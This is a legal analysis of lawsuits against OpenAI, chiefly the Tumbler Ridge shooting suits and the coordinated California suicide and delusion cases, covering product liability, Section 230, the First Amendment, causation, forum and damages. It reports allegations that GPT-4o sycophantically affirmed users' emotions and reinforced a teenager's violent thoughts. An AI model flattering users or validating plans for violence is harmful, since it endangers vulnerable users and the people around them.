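OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product. In the grouped San Francisco cases, it describes ChatGPT as a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reported that OpenAI made the same argument in October when it asked a Florida judge to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting.

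Courts have usually refused to treat ideas and information as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms, ate poisonous ones, and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Corley, held that the book's contents were not a product. But it accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product too. ChatGPT resembles both the encyclopedia and the software in some ways.

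California judges have disagreed about whether to treat social media platforms as products. In 2023, according to National Law Review, a state judge found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", while a federal judge in Corley's district declined to classify whole platforms and looked at each feature separately.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a teenager who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot, Judge Anne Conway took an approach like the second one. In May 2025 she let the product claims continue so far as they concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Her examples of possible defects included the lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI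 Can Proceed*, calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does.

His objection is stronger in the Tumbler Ridge cases than it was in *Garcia*. A jury can assess a missing age check without reading any conversations, but if the alleged defect is a vivid answer about firing a shotgun in a classroom, the jury has to judge the answer itself. The plaintiffs' most shocking evidence may therefore be the hardest to fit into a product claim. Their product claims are stronger when they criticize features, such as the system that failed to recognize a banned user who had come back.

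### California's two tests for a defective design

If ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs have to show that something was wrong with it. The Supreme Court of California set out two tests for this in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a plaintiff can win under either.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it turns out to be less safe than ordinary buyers would assume, as long as the person was using it as intended or in a way the maker could have predicted. The Raines rely on this test in their suit over their son's suicide (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026).

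Under the risk-benefit test, a jury decides whether the dangers of the design outweighed its advantages. It considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what users would have lost with it. In California, once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks, which is an unusual rule that favors plaintiffs.

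Sycophancy is a good thing to test because plaintiffs in most of the ChatGPT cases complain about it. The lawyers who asked San Francisco Superior Court to group the suicide and delusion cases described "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". Maya Gebala's lawyers say GPT-4o accepted and reinforced violent thoughts in much the same way.

An ordinary user probably expects ChatGPT to be pleasant and to continue a violent story if asked, but would not expect it to encourage someone describing an attack on real people. If the logs contain such encouragement, the plaintiffs have a good argument under the consumer-expectations test. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the Supreme Court of California limited that test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a design should be. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, but few know how a chatbot should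 handle months of conversation with a disturbed teenager, so Corley could decide that the jury should use only the risk-benefit test.

Under that test, OpenAI could point out that people find an agreeable chatbot easier to work with and less intimidating to ask for help. A more suspicious one would annoy novelists and might turn away lonely people who meant no harm. The plaintiffs would answer that ChatGPT could stay friendly and still challenge violent thoughts. They have some evidence that a less flattering design was feasible, since OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. If the risk-benefit test applies, the plaintiffs have a reasonable case that the design was defective, but proving that the sycophancy led to the shooting will be much harder.

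OpenAI could also argue that no engineer chose any particular reply. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, as writing that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a generative system makes the choices it does. That makes it difficult for a plaintiff's expert to identify the faulty part and propose a replacement, as the expert might in a case about a defective brake.

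But the plaintiffs can criticize how OpenAI trained and tested the model without explaining why it produced any particular sentence. The uncertainty may even hurt OpenAI, because under the risk-benefit test the company has to show that the design is worth its risks. That would be awkward to argue while saying that nobody can predict what the model will do.

The missing-warning claim looks weaker. In *Garcia*, Conway accepted the mother's statement that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. Van Rootselaar was 17 in June 2025, so the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs might argue that her mother would have acted on a warning too. But her mother was the first person Van Rootselaar killed, so her mother cannot say what she would have done.

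### Aiding and abetting

In California, a person is liable for someone else's wrong if they knew about it and gave substantial assistance or encouragement. The California Court of Appeal held in *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005) that the helper must have actually known about the specific wrong. It wasn't enough that the banks allegedly knew some of their customers were doing something illegal.

OpenAI's best precedent is probably *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which the US Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2023. After an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism law. They said the companies knew the group used their sites to recruit and raise money, did too little to remove it, and had algorithms that recommended its posts.

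Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrongdoing. The companies had provided the same service to the Islamic State as to billions of other people, and the plaintiffs had not connected that service to the nightclub attack. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), the court regarded the algorithms as passive and "agnostic" about what they delivered.

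*Taamneh* interpreted a federal statute, so it does not control a claim under state law. But Thomas based his reasoning on the general law of aiding and abetting, so Corley will probably find it persuasive.

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can point to real differences between their case and the Twitter case. They say OpenAI's reviewers knew about one particular user and what she had described. ChatGPT also wrote answers for her, whereas Twitter only passed on posts that other people had written. A hardware store that knows some of its customers are burglars isn't their accomplice when it sells them crowbars, but that changes if a customer tells the clerk he is planning a burglary and the clerk helps him choose the crowbar.

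The plaintiffs would have difficulty showing that OpenAI knowingly helped, because it closed the account, like a clerk who heard about the plan and refused to sell. Nobody at the company is known to have read the conversations before the review, and any help afterward came through another account, which OpenAI says it had not found. To show that OpenAI had knowledge at the time of any help, the plaintiffs might argue that ChatGPT's own processing of her messages counts as knowledge. Conway remarked in *Garcia* that a chatbot "is not a 'person'", though she was discussing constitutional rights. A court that agreed would be reluctant to say that a chatbot can know someone's plans in the legal sense.

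The plaintiffs might instead argue that OpenAI helped by keeping quiet. Thomas wrote of a similar argument that a claim based on a failure to act would be stronger if the law separately required the companies to act. This version of the claim would therefore need much the same duty as the negligence claim, and would be of little help to the plaintiffs if Corley rejects that duty.

*Garcia* helps them somewhat. Conway let an aiding and abetting claim continue against Google, which had provided technology and cloud services to Character Technologies. Google employees had warned in 2021 that users might read too much into a chatbot's text, and she thought this could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. She distinguished *Taamneh* because Google had tailored its services to one sophisticated customer. Goldman objects that Google or Character Technologies might have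 fixed the problem after 2021, a possibility Conway could not consider at that stage. Still, her ruling suggests that a warning from a company's own staff may be enough to get a claim past a motion to dismiss.

Jane Doe didn't bring an aiding and abetting claim, though her facts fit one better than the Tumbler Ridge facts do. She told OpenAI who was stalking her and how he was using ChatGPT, and she says he kept his access.

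### Section 230

Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. It bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

To use this defense against a claim over ChatGPT's replies, OpenAI would have to argue that someone else provided them. That might be the user who wrote the prompt, or the people who wrote the model's training text. Neither argument is very convincing. Someone who asks a question has not written the answer, and ChatGPT usually composes new sentences instead of displaying a stored document. Even if Van Rootselaar invented a violent scenario and ChatGPT only embellished it, OpenAI could be partly responsible for the result, which is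 all the definition requires.

Lawyers still dispute whether Section 230 protects OpenAI. Reason describes one side as arguing that it doesn't, because the chatbot is the speaker. The plaintiffs in a Florida State case also argue that it doesn't, because OpenAI is itself the information content provider, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. Altman may once have agreed that the law does not cover generative AI. Marcus, in *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all*, quotes a senator saying at a hearing that Altman had said so on a podcast. That is the senator's paraphrase, and it would not stop OpenAI from arguing the opposite in court.

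The courts have had little chance to decide this. Tran wrote in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (April 2026) that nobody had seriously raised Section 230 in a case about text written by AI. In August, Crowell & Moring still treated the question as undecided.

Tran thinks AI companies are avoiding a ruling that could also take away their free-speech defense. OpenAI has already won one case without Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely connected him to an embezzlement scheme. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds, partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken the text as fact, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

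In the closest recent ruling, *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), the court in Corley's district refused to apply Section 230 because Meta's generative AI had allegedly helped write advertisements on Facebook. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the court later dismissed the case because federal securities law overrode the plaintiffs' claims. Still, if helping to write someone else's advertisement can take a company outside Section 230, writing a whole reply should do so more easily.

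OpenAI will find less help than it might expect in the decisions that rejected suits against social media companies over mass shootings. Two of the most important concern racist attacks:

- **Buffalo, New York.** A gunman killed ten people in May 2022 at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighborhood. Families and survivors said that social media algorithms had radicalized him. An appeals court ruled for the companies by three votes to two in July 2025, relying on both Section 230 and the First Amendment, as Goldman, in *Social Media Services Aren’t Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*, reports. The case has since gone to New York's highest court, where Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) describes a brief that the institute filed on 31 July 2026.
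- **Charleston, South Carolina.** The daughter of a pastor whom a gunman killed at his church in 2015 sued Meta over what its algorithms had shown the gunman. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that Section 230 barred her suit, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Both killers had allegedly absorbed ideas from other users' posts, so the companies could argue that the plaintiffs were blaming them for someone else's words. OpenAI cannot easily argue this about ChatGPT. Judges disagree even on the easier question of recommendations. In a 2024 case about a dangerous challenge on TikTok, another federal appeals court treated the platform's personalized recommendations as its own speech.

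A case against Meta and Google shows the same difference. A Los Angeles jury found them liable for harming a young woman's mental health. In June 2026, Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. ChatGPT generated its replies to Van Rootselaar instead of displaying other people's posts.

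Even a good Section 230 defense has become less useful in Corley's court. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the law protects a company from liability but not from being sued. A company that loses a Section 230 motion will now usually have to go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before it can appeal. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology blog Techdirt, strongly objects, arguing that the law's main value was in ending bad cases early.

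The claim about the police is slightly different because it concerns how OpenAI responded to messages that Van Rootselaar wrote, which are clearly someone else's content. But calling the RCMP would not have involved publishing, editing or removing those messages.

The Ninth Circuit considered a similar claim in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016). A woman alleged that two men who used a modeling website to find victims had raped her, and that the site's owner knew about them but did not warn users. The court held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because the owner could have warned users without changing anything they had posted. The owner had learned about the men from outside the site, whereas OpenAI learned about Van Rootselaar by reading her conversations. Corley might think this difference matters, but Section 230 probably does not protect OpenAI from a claim based only on its failure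 to alert the police.

Congress could give AI companies a broader defense. In March 2026 the White House recommended barring states from making AI developers pay when other people use their models to break the law, according to Tran. Corley cannot dismiss a case because of a recommendation, but if Congress enacted it, the law might protect OpenAI from the aiding and abetting claim and perhaps from the negligence claims too, since all of them arise from a crime by a user. Tran points out that courts would still have to decide where to draw the line between a company's design and the user's conduct.

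### Does the First Amendment protect ChatGPT's replies?

OpenAI argued in its November motion that conversations with chatbots deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games, McIntyre reported. A 2011 US Supreme Court ruling gives the comparison some support. The court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, and rejected the idea that games lose their protection because players take part in the story.

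If ChatGPT's replies had the same protection, most claims based on them would probably fail. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, writes that plaintiffs would then have to meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement. Under that test, the speaker must intend to produce imminent lawless action, and the words must be likely to produce it. It is hard to imagine the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs proving that OpenAI had that intent.

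But an author does not write a book in response to one reader's plans, and a game studio doesn't normally learn that a particular player is considering a real attack. The more ChatGPT adapted its replies to Van Rootselaar, the less those replies resemble a published novel.

Courts have also sometimes held people liable for dangerous words. In *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to listeners who reached a traveling disc jockey first, and two teenagers racing after him forced another driver off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station and rejected its free-speech defense.

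Later California judges read *Weirum* narrowly. In 1988 an appeals court refused to hold the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company liable for the suicide of a 19-year-old fan, partly because they had not been urging him on in real time. ChatGPT's replies fall somewhere between the *Weirum* broadcast and Osbourne's record. Like the broadcast, they arrive in real time, but a general discussion of violence doesn't instruct the user to act, as the broadcast did when it told listeners to hurry somewhere.

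The closest precedent on practical advice may be *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), about a manual for contract killers. A reader used it to murder three people, and a federal appeals court let their relatives sue the publisher for aiding and abetting. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession and can point to ChatGPT's rules against giving that kind of help.

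*Garcia* was the first major attempt to use the First Amendment in a suit over a death linked to a chatbot. Character Technologies argued mainly that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. According to Goldman, this avoided the awkward question of who was speaking. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She said the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) were speech.

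Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong, because stringing words together is what speech is. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), by the advocacy group TechFreedom, also attacks the ruling. The critics have a good point about the word "speech", since a law that banned chatbots from discussing an election would obviously raise a First Amendment problem. But that doesn't mean a company can never be liable for what its chatbot writes. Conway could have called the output speech and then asked whether the design claims punished the company for its ideas or for something else.

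She never returned to the question. According to National Law Review, she refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal before the case was over. News of a likely settlement broke in January 2026, and by March TechFreedom had reported that the case was settled. No appeals court reviewed her ruling, and Corley can disagree with it.

The First Amendment is a poor defense against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because that claim is not based on what ChatGPT said. OpenAI might argue that a reporting duty would force it to speak, or that users would censor themselves for fear of a police visit. The first argument is weak, since states already require doctors and teachers to report suspected child abuse. The second is more serious, but it is mainly a reason to keep the duty narrow.

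The plaintiffs could accidentally revive the defense by arguing that OpenAI had a duty because ChatGPT's replies had made Van Rootselaar more dangerous. That argument would again rely on what ChatGPT said, and OpenAI could respond that protected speech can't be the source of the duty.

### When does a killer's own choice break the chain?

Even if ChatGPT was defective, Van Rootselaar decided to kill. The law of proximate cause limits how far responsibility for a harm extends, and judges once commonly held that a defendant was not responsible for harm caused by someone else's deliberate crime.

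California's modern rule depends more on foreseeability. A careless defendant can still be liable for harm from someone else's crime if the defendant should have guarded against that kind of crime. A hotel clerk who gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can't escape liability just because the stranger chose to rob the guest.

Suits that blame media for violence often fail here because the link between the two is so remote. After a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, families sued Meta in Los Angeles because he had allegedly seen Instagram posts that glamorized a gunmaker's weapons. The court found that the gunman was the proximate cause of the deaths and that Meta's conduct was too "attenuated" from them, according to Gibson Dunn (2025), the firm that defended Meta. Judge William Highberger also worried about "limitless liability" for violence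 anywhere in the world, according to MyNewsLA (2026). The families appealed in January 2026.

They had also sued Activision, the maker of the *Call of Duty* games. Activision is a closer comparison to OpenAI, because a game is the company's own content and OpenAI likens ChatGPT to video games. Highberger had denied Activision's request to end the claims against it on free-speech grounds, but he later dismissed them because the families had not alleged "legally cognizable causation and duty", MyNewsLA reported. So OpenAI could lose its First Amendment argument and still defeat the product claim on causation.

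The plaintiffs would answer that Activision did not write personal replies to the Uvalde gunman. If the logs show that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar advice she then used in the attack, the connection is much closer than with a game that millions of people play harmlessly. If they show only that it made her feel understood, or told her things she could have found in a library, Highberger's reasoning would apply fairly well. OpenAI made a similar argument in its October motion over the Florida State shooting, saying, according to Law360, that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information.

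The killer's own decision to attack is a weaker defense to the claim that OpenAI should have alerted the police, because such a report is meant to prevent violence by the user. The Supreme Court of California considered a comparable failure to report in *Landeros v. Flood* (1976). A doctor treated an injured baby, failed to recognize signs of abuse, and sent her home without alerting the authorities. Her mother and her mother's partner then injured her again. The court held that their later crimes did not automatically excuse the doctor, because a jury could find that more abuse was foreseeable.

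If OpenAI's reviewers did conclude that Van Rootselaar might shoot people, the company can hardly argue that a shooting was too unexpected for it to be liable. *Landeros* helps the plaintiffs less with the eight months that passed before the attack, because the doctor in that case could have expected the authorities to step in before the baby went home. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs still have to prove that the RCMP would have found a way to stop Van Rootselaar.

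## Which court should hear the cases?

OpenAI wants Judge Corley to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits so that the plaintiffs have to start again in British Columbia. In the suits over suicides and delusions, the dispute was whether one California judge should manage them all. The answers to these questions could decide how much money a family can recover, which country's law applies, and which lawyers run the case, although neither question is about whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

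### When can an American court send a case abroad?

OpenAI relies on *forum non conveniens*, a rule that lets a court dismiss a case that would be better heard in another country. The leading decision, *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), concerned a small plane that crashed in Scotland, killing the pilot and five passengers, all Scottish. The passengers' estates sued the American makers of the plane and its propeller in the United States, and their representative admitted that she sued there because American law was more generous. The US Supreme Court ruled that the trial judge was entitled to dismiss the case.

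A judge first asks whether an adequate court exists elsewhere, meaning one that has power over the defendant and can offer the plaintiff some remedy. If so, the judge weighs private and public interests. The private interests are practical matters, such as where the evidence is, whether the court can force witnesses to testify, and how much it would cost to bring them. The public interests include which community has the greater stake in the dispute, how busy the courts are, and whether the judge would have to apply unfamiliar foreign law.

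The defendant has to show that these interests favor the other court. Courts normally give a plaintiff's choice of court a lot of weight, but *Piper* gave less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice, because a foreign plaintiff has probably not come to the United States for convenience.

Under *Piper*, the possibility of a smaller award abroad also should not ordinarily carry much weight unless the foreign remedy is so poor that it is "no remedy at all". In *Lueck v. Sundstrand* (2001), the Ninth Circuit applied this rule strictly to New Zealanders suing over a plane crash in their own country. New Zealand law barred them from suing for ordinary damages because the state compensates accident victims through its own scheme. The court still considered New Zealand an adequate forum and upheld the dismissal.

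### OpenAI's case for British Columbia

MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reported OpenAI's argument on 2 September, the day the plaintiffs' lawyers filed the thirty new suits. OpenAI pointed out that the victims, police officers, mental health providers, school officials and much of the evidence about causation are in British Columbia, where a California court can't compel anyone to testify. It also said that the suits would overlap with Canada's "ongoing examination of its own institutions and policy choices".

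*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI had filed dozens of such motions by 18 September. In one, the company listed policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools as matters for British Columbia's courts and jurors. OpenAI said the province's interest in understanding the shooting far outweighed California's "generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state".

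The point about causation is a good one. The plaintiffs need evidence of what the RCMP would have done with a report, but the officers who went to the shooter's home, the doctors who treated her and the records of the guns that police took and returned are all in Canada. Corley could ask a Canadian court to take evidence from unwilling witnesses. Canadian courts often agree to such requests, but the process is slow, and a jury in San Francisco might see only a recording or a transcript.

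OpenAI could also draw a further argument from *Piper*. The Supreme Court thought it unfair that the manufacturers could not bring the Scottish plane's operator and the pilot's estate into the American case. OpenAI would have similar difficulty bringing in the RCMP, because American law generally protects foreign governments from suits over acts in their own countries. In British Columbia, the company could ask the court to make the police pay part of any damages.

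### The plaintiffs' answer

The individual plaintiffs replied on 5 November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing Van Rootselaar's account was based in California, as McIntyre reported. They also argued that under British Columbia's wrongful-death rules, some families might recover little more than the cost of a funeral.

The first argument is legally stronger. Most of the evidence about OpenAI's decision is in California, including the people and documents that could show what the reviewers recommended, whether anyone overruled them, and why. Most of the evidence about the consequences is in Canada. If the cases were heard in British Columbia, the plaintiffs would not lose access to the California witnesses entirely, because American law lets a US court order witnesses to give evidence for a foreign case. But British Columbia's rules normally allow each side to question only one representative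 of an opposing company before trial, and the plaintiffs want to hear from several people at OpenAI.

Companies also rarely complain that their home court is inconvenient. In *Carijano v. Occidental Petroleum* (2011), indigenous Peruvians sued an oil company, then based in Los Angeles, over pollution in the Amazon. The Ninth Circuit reversed a decision to send the case to Peru, partly because California has a significant interest in giving people harmed by its companies a place to sue. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of California's interest as merely general.

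The province then weakened OpenAI's argument considerably by suing in the same court on 21 September. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province, like the families, alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police. OpenAI had said that British Columbia's public interests required a trial in the province, but the government responsible for those interests chose California, as did the school district. As parties, the province and the school district have to produce their own relevant documents and officials, so OpenAI now has less difficulty obtaining Canadian evidence, though the RCMP, a federal force, remains outside the case.

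The province's choice of California isn't decisive, because the province is seeking money and has the same reasons as any plaintiff to prefer suing there. OpenAI can also point out that Maya Gebala's mother originally sued in British Columbia, which suggests that her lawyers considered its courts at least usable.

OpenAI has taken the opposite position in Ontario, where Canadian news organizations are suing it for copyright infringement. It argued that the case belonged in the United States because it had trained its models outside Ontario. According to BetaKit's *Cohere and OpenAI lose key motions in high-stakes copyright fights*, the judge found that OpenAI had not shown the United States to be "clearly more appropriate". One of the plaintiffs, The Canadian Press, has also supplied much of the news coverage of the Tumbler Ridge litigation.

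OpenAI's two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since copyright law depends heavily on where the copying took place, but they suggest that convenience is not the company's only concern. It doesn't seem to be the plaintiffs' only concern either. John Rice, their lead Canadian lawyer, said that Canadian damages "are massively dwarfed by the opportunity for damages available in California", as quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Broader remedies, no caps on damages*. OpenAI's lawyers will probably quote this statement, which is very similar to the admission in *Piper*.

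The plaintiffs seem more likely than not to keep their cases in California. OpenAI is being sued in its home state over a decision its staff made there, and two important public bodies from British Columbia also want the cases heard there. But trial judges have a lot of discretion here, and American courts have often dismissed foreigners' suits over deaths abroad.

### What could the family of a murdered child recover?

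In April, the plaintiffs' Vancouver firm gave three reasons for avoiding Canadian courts, according to Knight. It said Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, the largest punitive award there was C$1.5 million, and British Columbia offers very little to the families of children who are killed.

The Supreme Court of Canada set the cap at C$100,000 in 1978 and allowed for inflation. The cap matters most to survivors, such as Maya Gebala. It does not limit what she could recover for medical care or lost earnings, which could be far larger than the cap for a child with catastrophic injuries.

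The figure for punitive damages is wrong if it refers to all of Canada, which is how iPhone in Canada's *Tumbler Ridge Families Sue OpenAI in California Over Shooter Warnings* (2026) interpreted it. In 2015 a Quebec judge ordered tobacco companies to pay more than C$130 million in punitive damages, but that was in a class action for about a million smokers. The firm's broader point, that a single Canadian family should not expect a large punitive award, is fair.

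The rules on wrongful death matter more to bereaved parents than either of these figures. British Columbia's Family Compensation Act compensates close relatives mainly for financial losses, such as the support a parent would have provided, and not for grief or the loss of a child's company. Parents can sometimes recover the value of the help a child would have given them later in life, but few can prove that a 12-year-old would have supported them. The firm therefore says that relatives of children killed through someone's wrongdoing recover nothing "in most cases". It also says the children's estates can't sue OpenAI for damages in the province.

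California lets parents recover damages for the loss of a child's love and companionship. CFJC Today quotes Christopher Robinette, a professor at Southwestern Law School in Los Angeles, as saying that the state caps wrongful-death damages only in medical malpractice cases. He was not surprised that the families had sued in California.

Suppose a 12-year-old dies instantly. The funeral costs C$15,000, and the parents can't show that the child would have supported them. A California jury values their loss at US$100,000 a year for 40 years and finds OpenAI 20 percent at fault. These amounts are invented, and a real jury could award much more or nothing.

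| | British Columbia law | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Funeral | C$15,000 | US$15,000 |
| Loss of the child's future financial help | C$0 | US$0 |
| Loss of the child's companionship | Not available | US$4,000,000 |
| Total damages | C$15,000 | US$4,015,000 |
| OpenAI's payment if it is 20% at fault | C$15,000 | US$815,000 |

OpenAI would pay the full amount in British Columbia because a wrongdoer there is normally liable for all of a blameless victim's loss, even if someone else was more at fault. In California it would pay for the whole funeral but only a fifth of the $4 million. The California payment would still be more than 50 times as large, before adjusting for the exchange rate. If the lawyers took a third, the parents would keep about US$543,000.

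A family in British Columbia might reasonably decide not to sue, because the legal work would cost far more than C$15,000 and the losing side there usually has to pay part of the winner's costs. The plaintiffs' best answer to *Piper* is therefore that the parents of a murdered child could not afford to use their right to sue in British Columbia. *Lueck* makes that answer harder to accept, though New Zealand at least paid accident victims through its public scheme.

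Punitive damages in California are more complicated than the families' lawyers sometimes suggest. A family cannot recover them in a wrongful-death claim and has to seek them through the dead person's estate, which usually means showing that the victim lived at least briefly after the injury. Maya Gebala, who survived, can ask for them directly.

### Whose law would a California court apply?

Keeping the cases in San Francisco would not guarantee that California law governs them. A federal court hearing state-law claims follows the rules of the state where it sits for choosing between conflicting laws. Under California's rules, the judge asks whether the two places' laws differ, whether each place has an interest in applying its own, and which place's interest would suffer more if the other's law applied. The judge can choose the law separately for each issue, so California law could govern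 whether OpenAI had a duty to warn the police while British Columbia law governed the damages.

The plaintiffs can cite *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974). A man from Mexico died in a car crash in California, and Mexican law would have limited his family's damages. The Supreme Court of California refused to apply the limit, reasoning that it was meant to protect Mexican defendants from heavy payments, and these defendants were Californian. By the same reasoning, British Columbia has little interest in using its damages rules to protect OpenAI, especially when the province's government is suing the company.

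OpenAI can answer that the crash in *Hurtado* happened in California and the Tumbler Ridge killings in British Columbia. In *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), the Supreme Court of California applied Oklahoma law against a man who had developed cancer after being near asbestos there decades earlier, even though he had since moved to California. The court gave great weight to a state's interest in setting the rules for conduct within its borders. But OpenAI's staff made the decision about the police in California, so *McCann* may help the plaintiffs more than the company on that claim.

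If Corley kept the cases but applied British Columbia's damages rules, the bereaved parents would get an American jury and wider access to OpenAI's documents, but they might recover only funeral costs. For them, the choice of law may matter more than the choice of court. If the cases went to British Columbia, the court would probably apply the province's own law, because Canadian courts generally apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred, and a judge there would most likely find that it occurred in the province, where everyone died.

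In September, OpenAI called the disputed questions "significant issues of British Columbia law and public policy", but in November it challenged the duty to warn under California law. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, and judges do not normally treat this as a concession.

### Has anyone ruled on the location?

As of 5 December 2026, no ruling or hearing date had been reported for OpenAI's request to move the cases to British Columbia. Corley's order of 3 December was about sealing the chat logs, and her brief answer on British Columbia's privacy law gives little indication of how she will treat the province's wider interests.

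La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026), published on 30 October, reports that OpenAI was contesting the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents, not a ruling on where to hold the trial. The commissioner's office had asked OpenAI for information about its policies and how its applications had interacted with Van Rootselaar. The office said the company did not comply, so it opened an investigation in June and issued the order in September. The investigation covers how ChatGPT uses personal information in its replies, including whether those replies might influence people's behavior.

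OpenAI is entitled to ask a court to review that order, and doing so does not contradict its view that the province's courts should hear the lawsuits. But the timing is awkward. Weichel reported in September that OpenAI had told the American court it would be easier to compel evidence in British Columbia. In October, the company was in a British Columbia court trying to avoid handing over evidence.

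### Why did OpenAI want the San Francisco cases grouped?

California can assign one judge to complex suits that were filed in different counties but raise common questions. This is called a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, or JCCP. Each plaintiff keeps a separate case, and the judge can still hold separate trials. The judge mainly handles the shared work before trial, such as arguments about the law and demands for documents. JCCP 5431 groups the state-court suits over harm attributed to ChatGPT.

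In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Lanier Law Firm asked for the cases to be heard together. Their petition, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's order, covered their own seven suits and Raine. They estimated that the eight cases would require sworn testimony from at least 20 OpenAI personnel, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. They argued that separate judges would have to decide the same new questions, including the First Amendment defense, and might disagree. They also argued that large groups of injury cases almost never settle until they are brought together.

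Judge Stephen Murphy held a hearing on 30 January 2026 and agreed. His written order of 3 February lists twelve cases, five each from Los Angeles and San Francisco and one each from Alameda and San Diego. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted thirteen, probably because the lawyers had listed another suit, which Murphy left out for lack of evidence that they had given proper notice. The original eight cases all concerned GPT-4o, and Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says the proceeding is about whether that model is a defective product.

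OpenAI filed a brief in support. It had also asked for a pause in the litigation, and a hearing on that request was set for 19 February. Murphy took the request off the calendar because his order had already paused everything until a new judge took over. During the pause, the plaintiffs could not ask a judge to make OpenAI hand over documents, but both sides still had to discuss existing disagreements about them in good faith.

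A company facing many similar suits has other reasons to want one judge. It would have to produce its documents and executives only once. Having one judge can also limit a risk that falls mostly on defendants. If OpenAI lost a trial over GPT-4o's design, plaintiffs in other cases could ask their judges to treat the issue as settled, because OpenAI had already had its chance to contest it. If OpenAI won, it could not use the verdict the same way against families who had not taken part in that trial. Grouping the cases does not remove this risk, but it lets one judge choose the order of the trials and rule on the legal questions first.

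### Why did Edelson's clients object?

The Raines and First County Bank, which represents Suzanne Adams's estate, filed an opposition. Both are clients of Edelson PC, so the one objecting lawyer the Daily Journal mentions was presumably from that firm. Murphy's order records their objection but not their reasons.

The Raines had sued more than two months before the next family. A plaintiff with a strong, well-known case has little to gain from waiting for newer cases to reach the same stage. The bank could also argue that its case was different, because Adams was the victim of a ChatGPT user, not a user herself.

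The Raines' fear of delay was reasonable. Murphy ordered the pause in February, and the new judge, Ethan Schulman, did not approve a leadership team for the plaintiffs until August. Edelson has complained that OpenAI tried to slow down earlier cases, according to CFJC Today. But some of the delay came from organizing a dozen suits, and the families who sued later may get to trial sooner than if they had started alone.

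The law firms also had a stake in who controlled the cases. Lead lawyers in grouped litigation write the main briefs, question the important witnesses and negotiate with the defendant, and judges often let them collect part of the other firms' fees for this work. The firms that asked for coordination had as much reason to want those positions as Edelson PC had to keep control of Raine, so neither side's arguments about efficiency were entirely disinterested.

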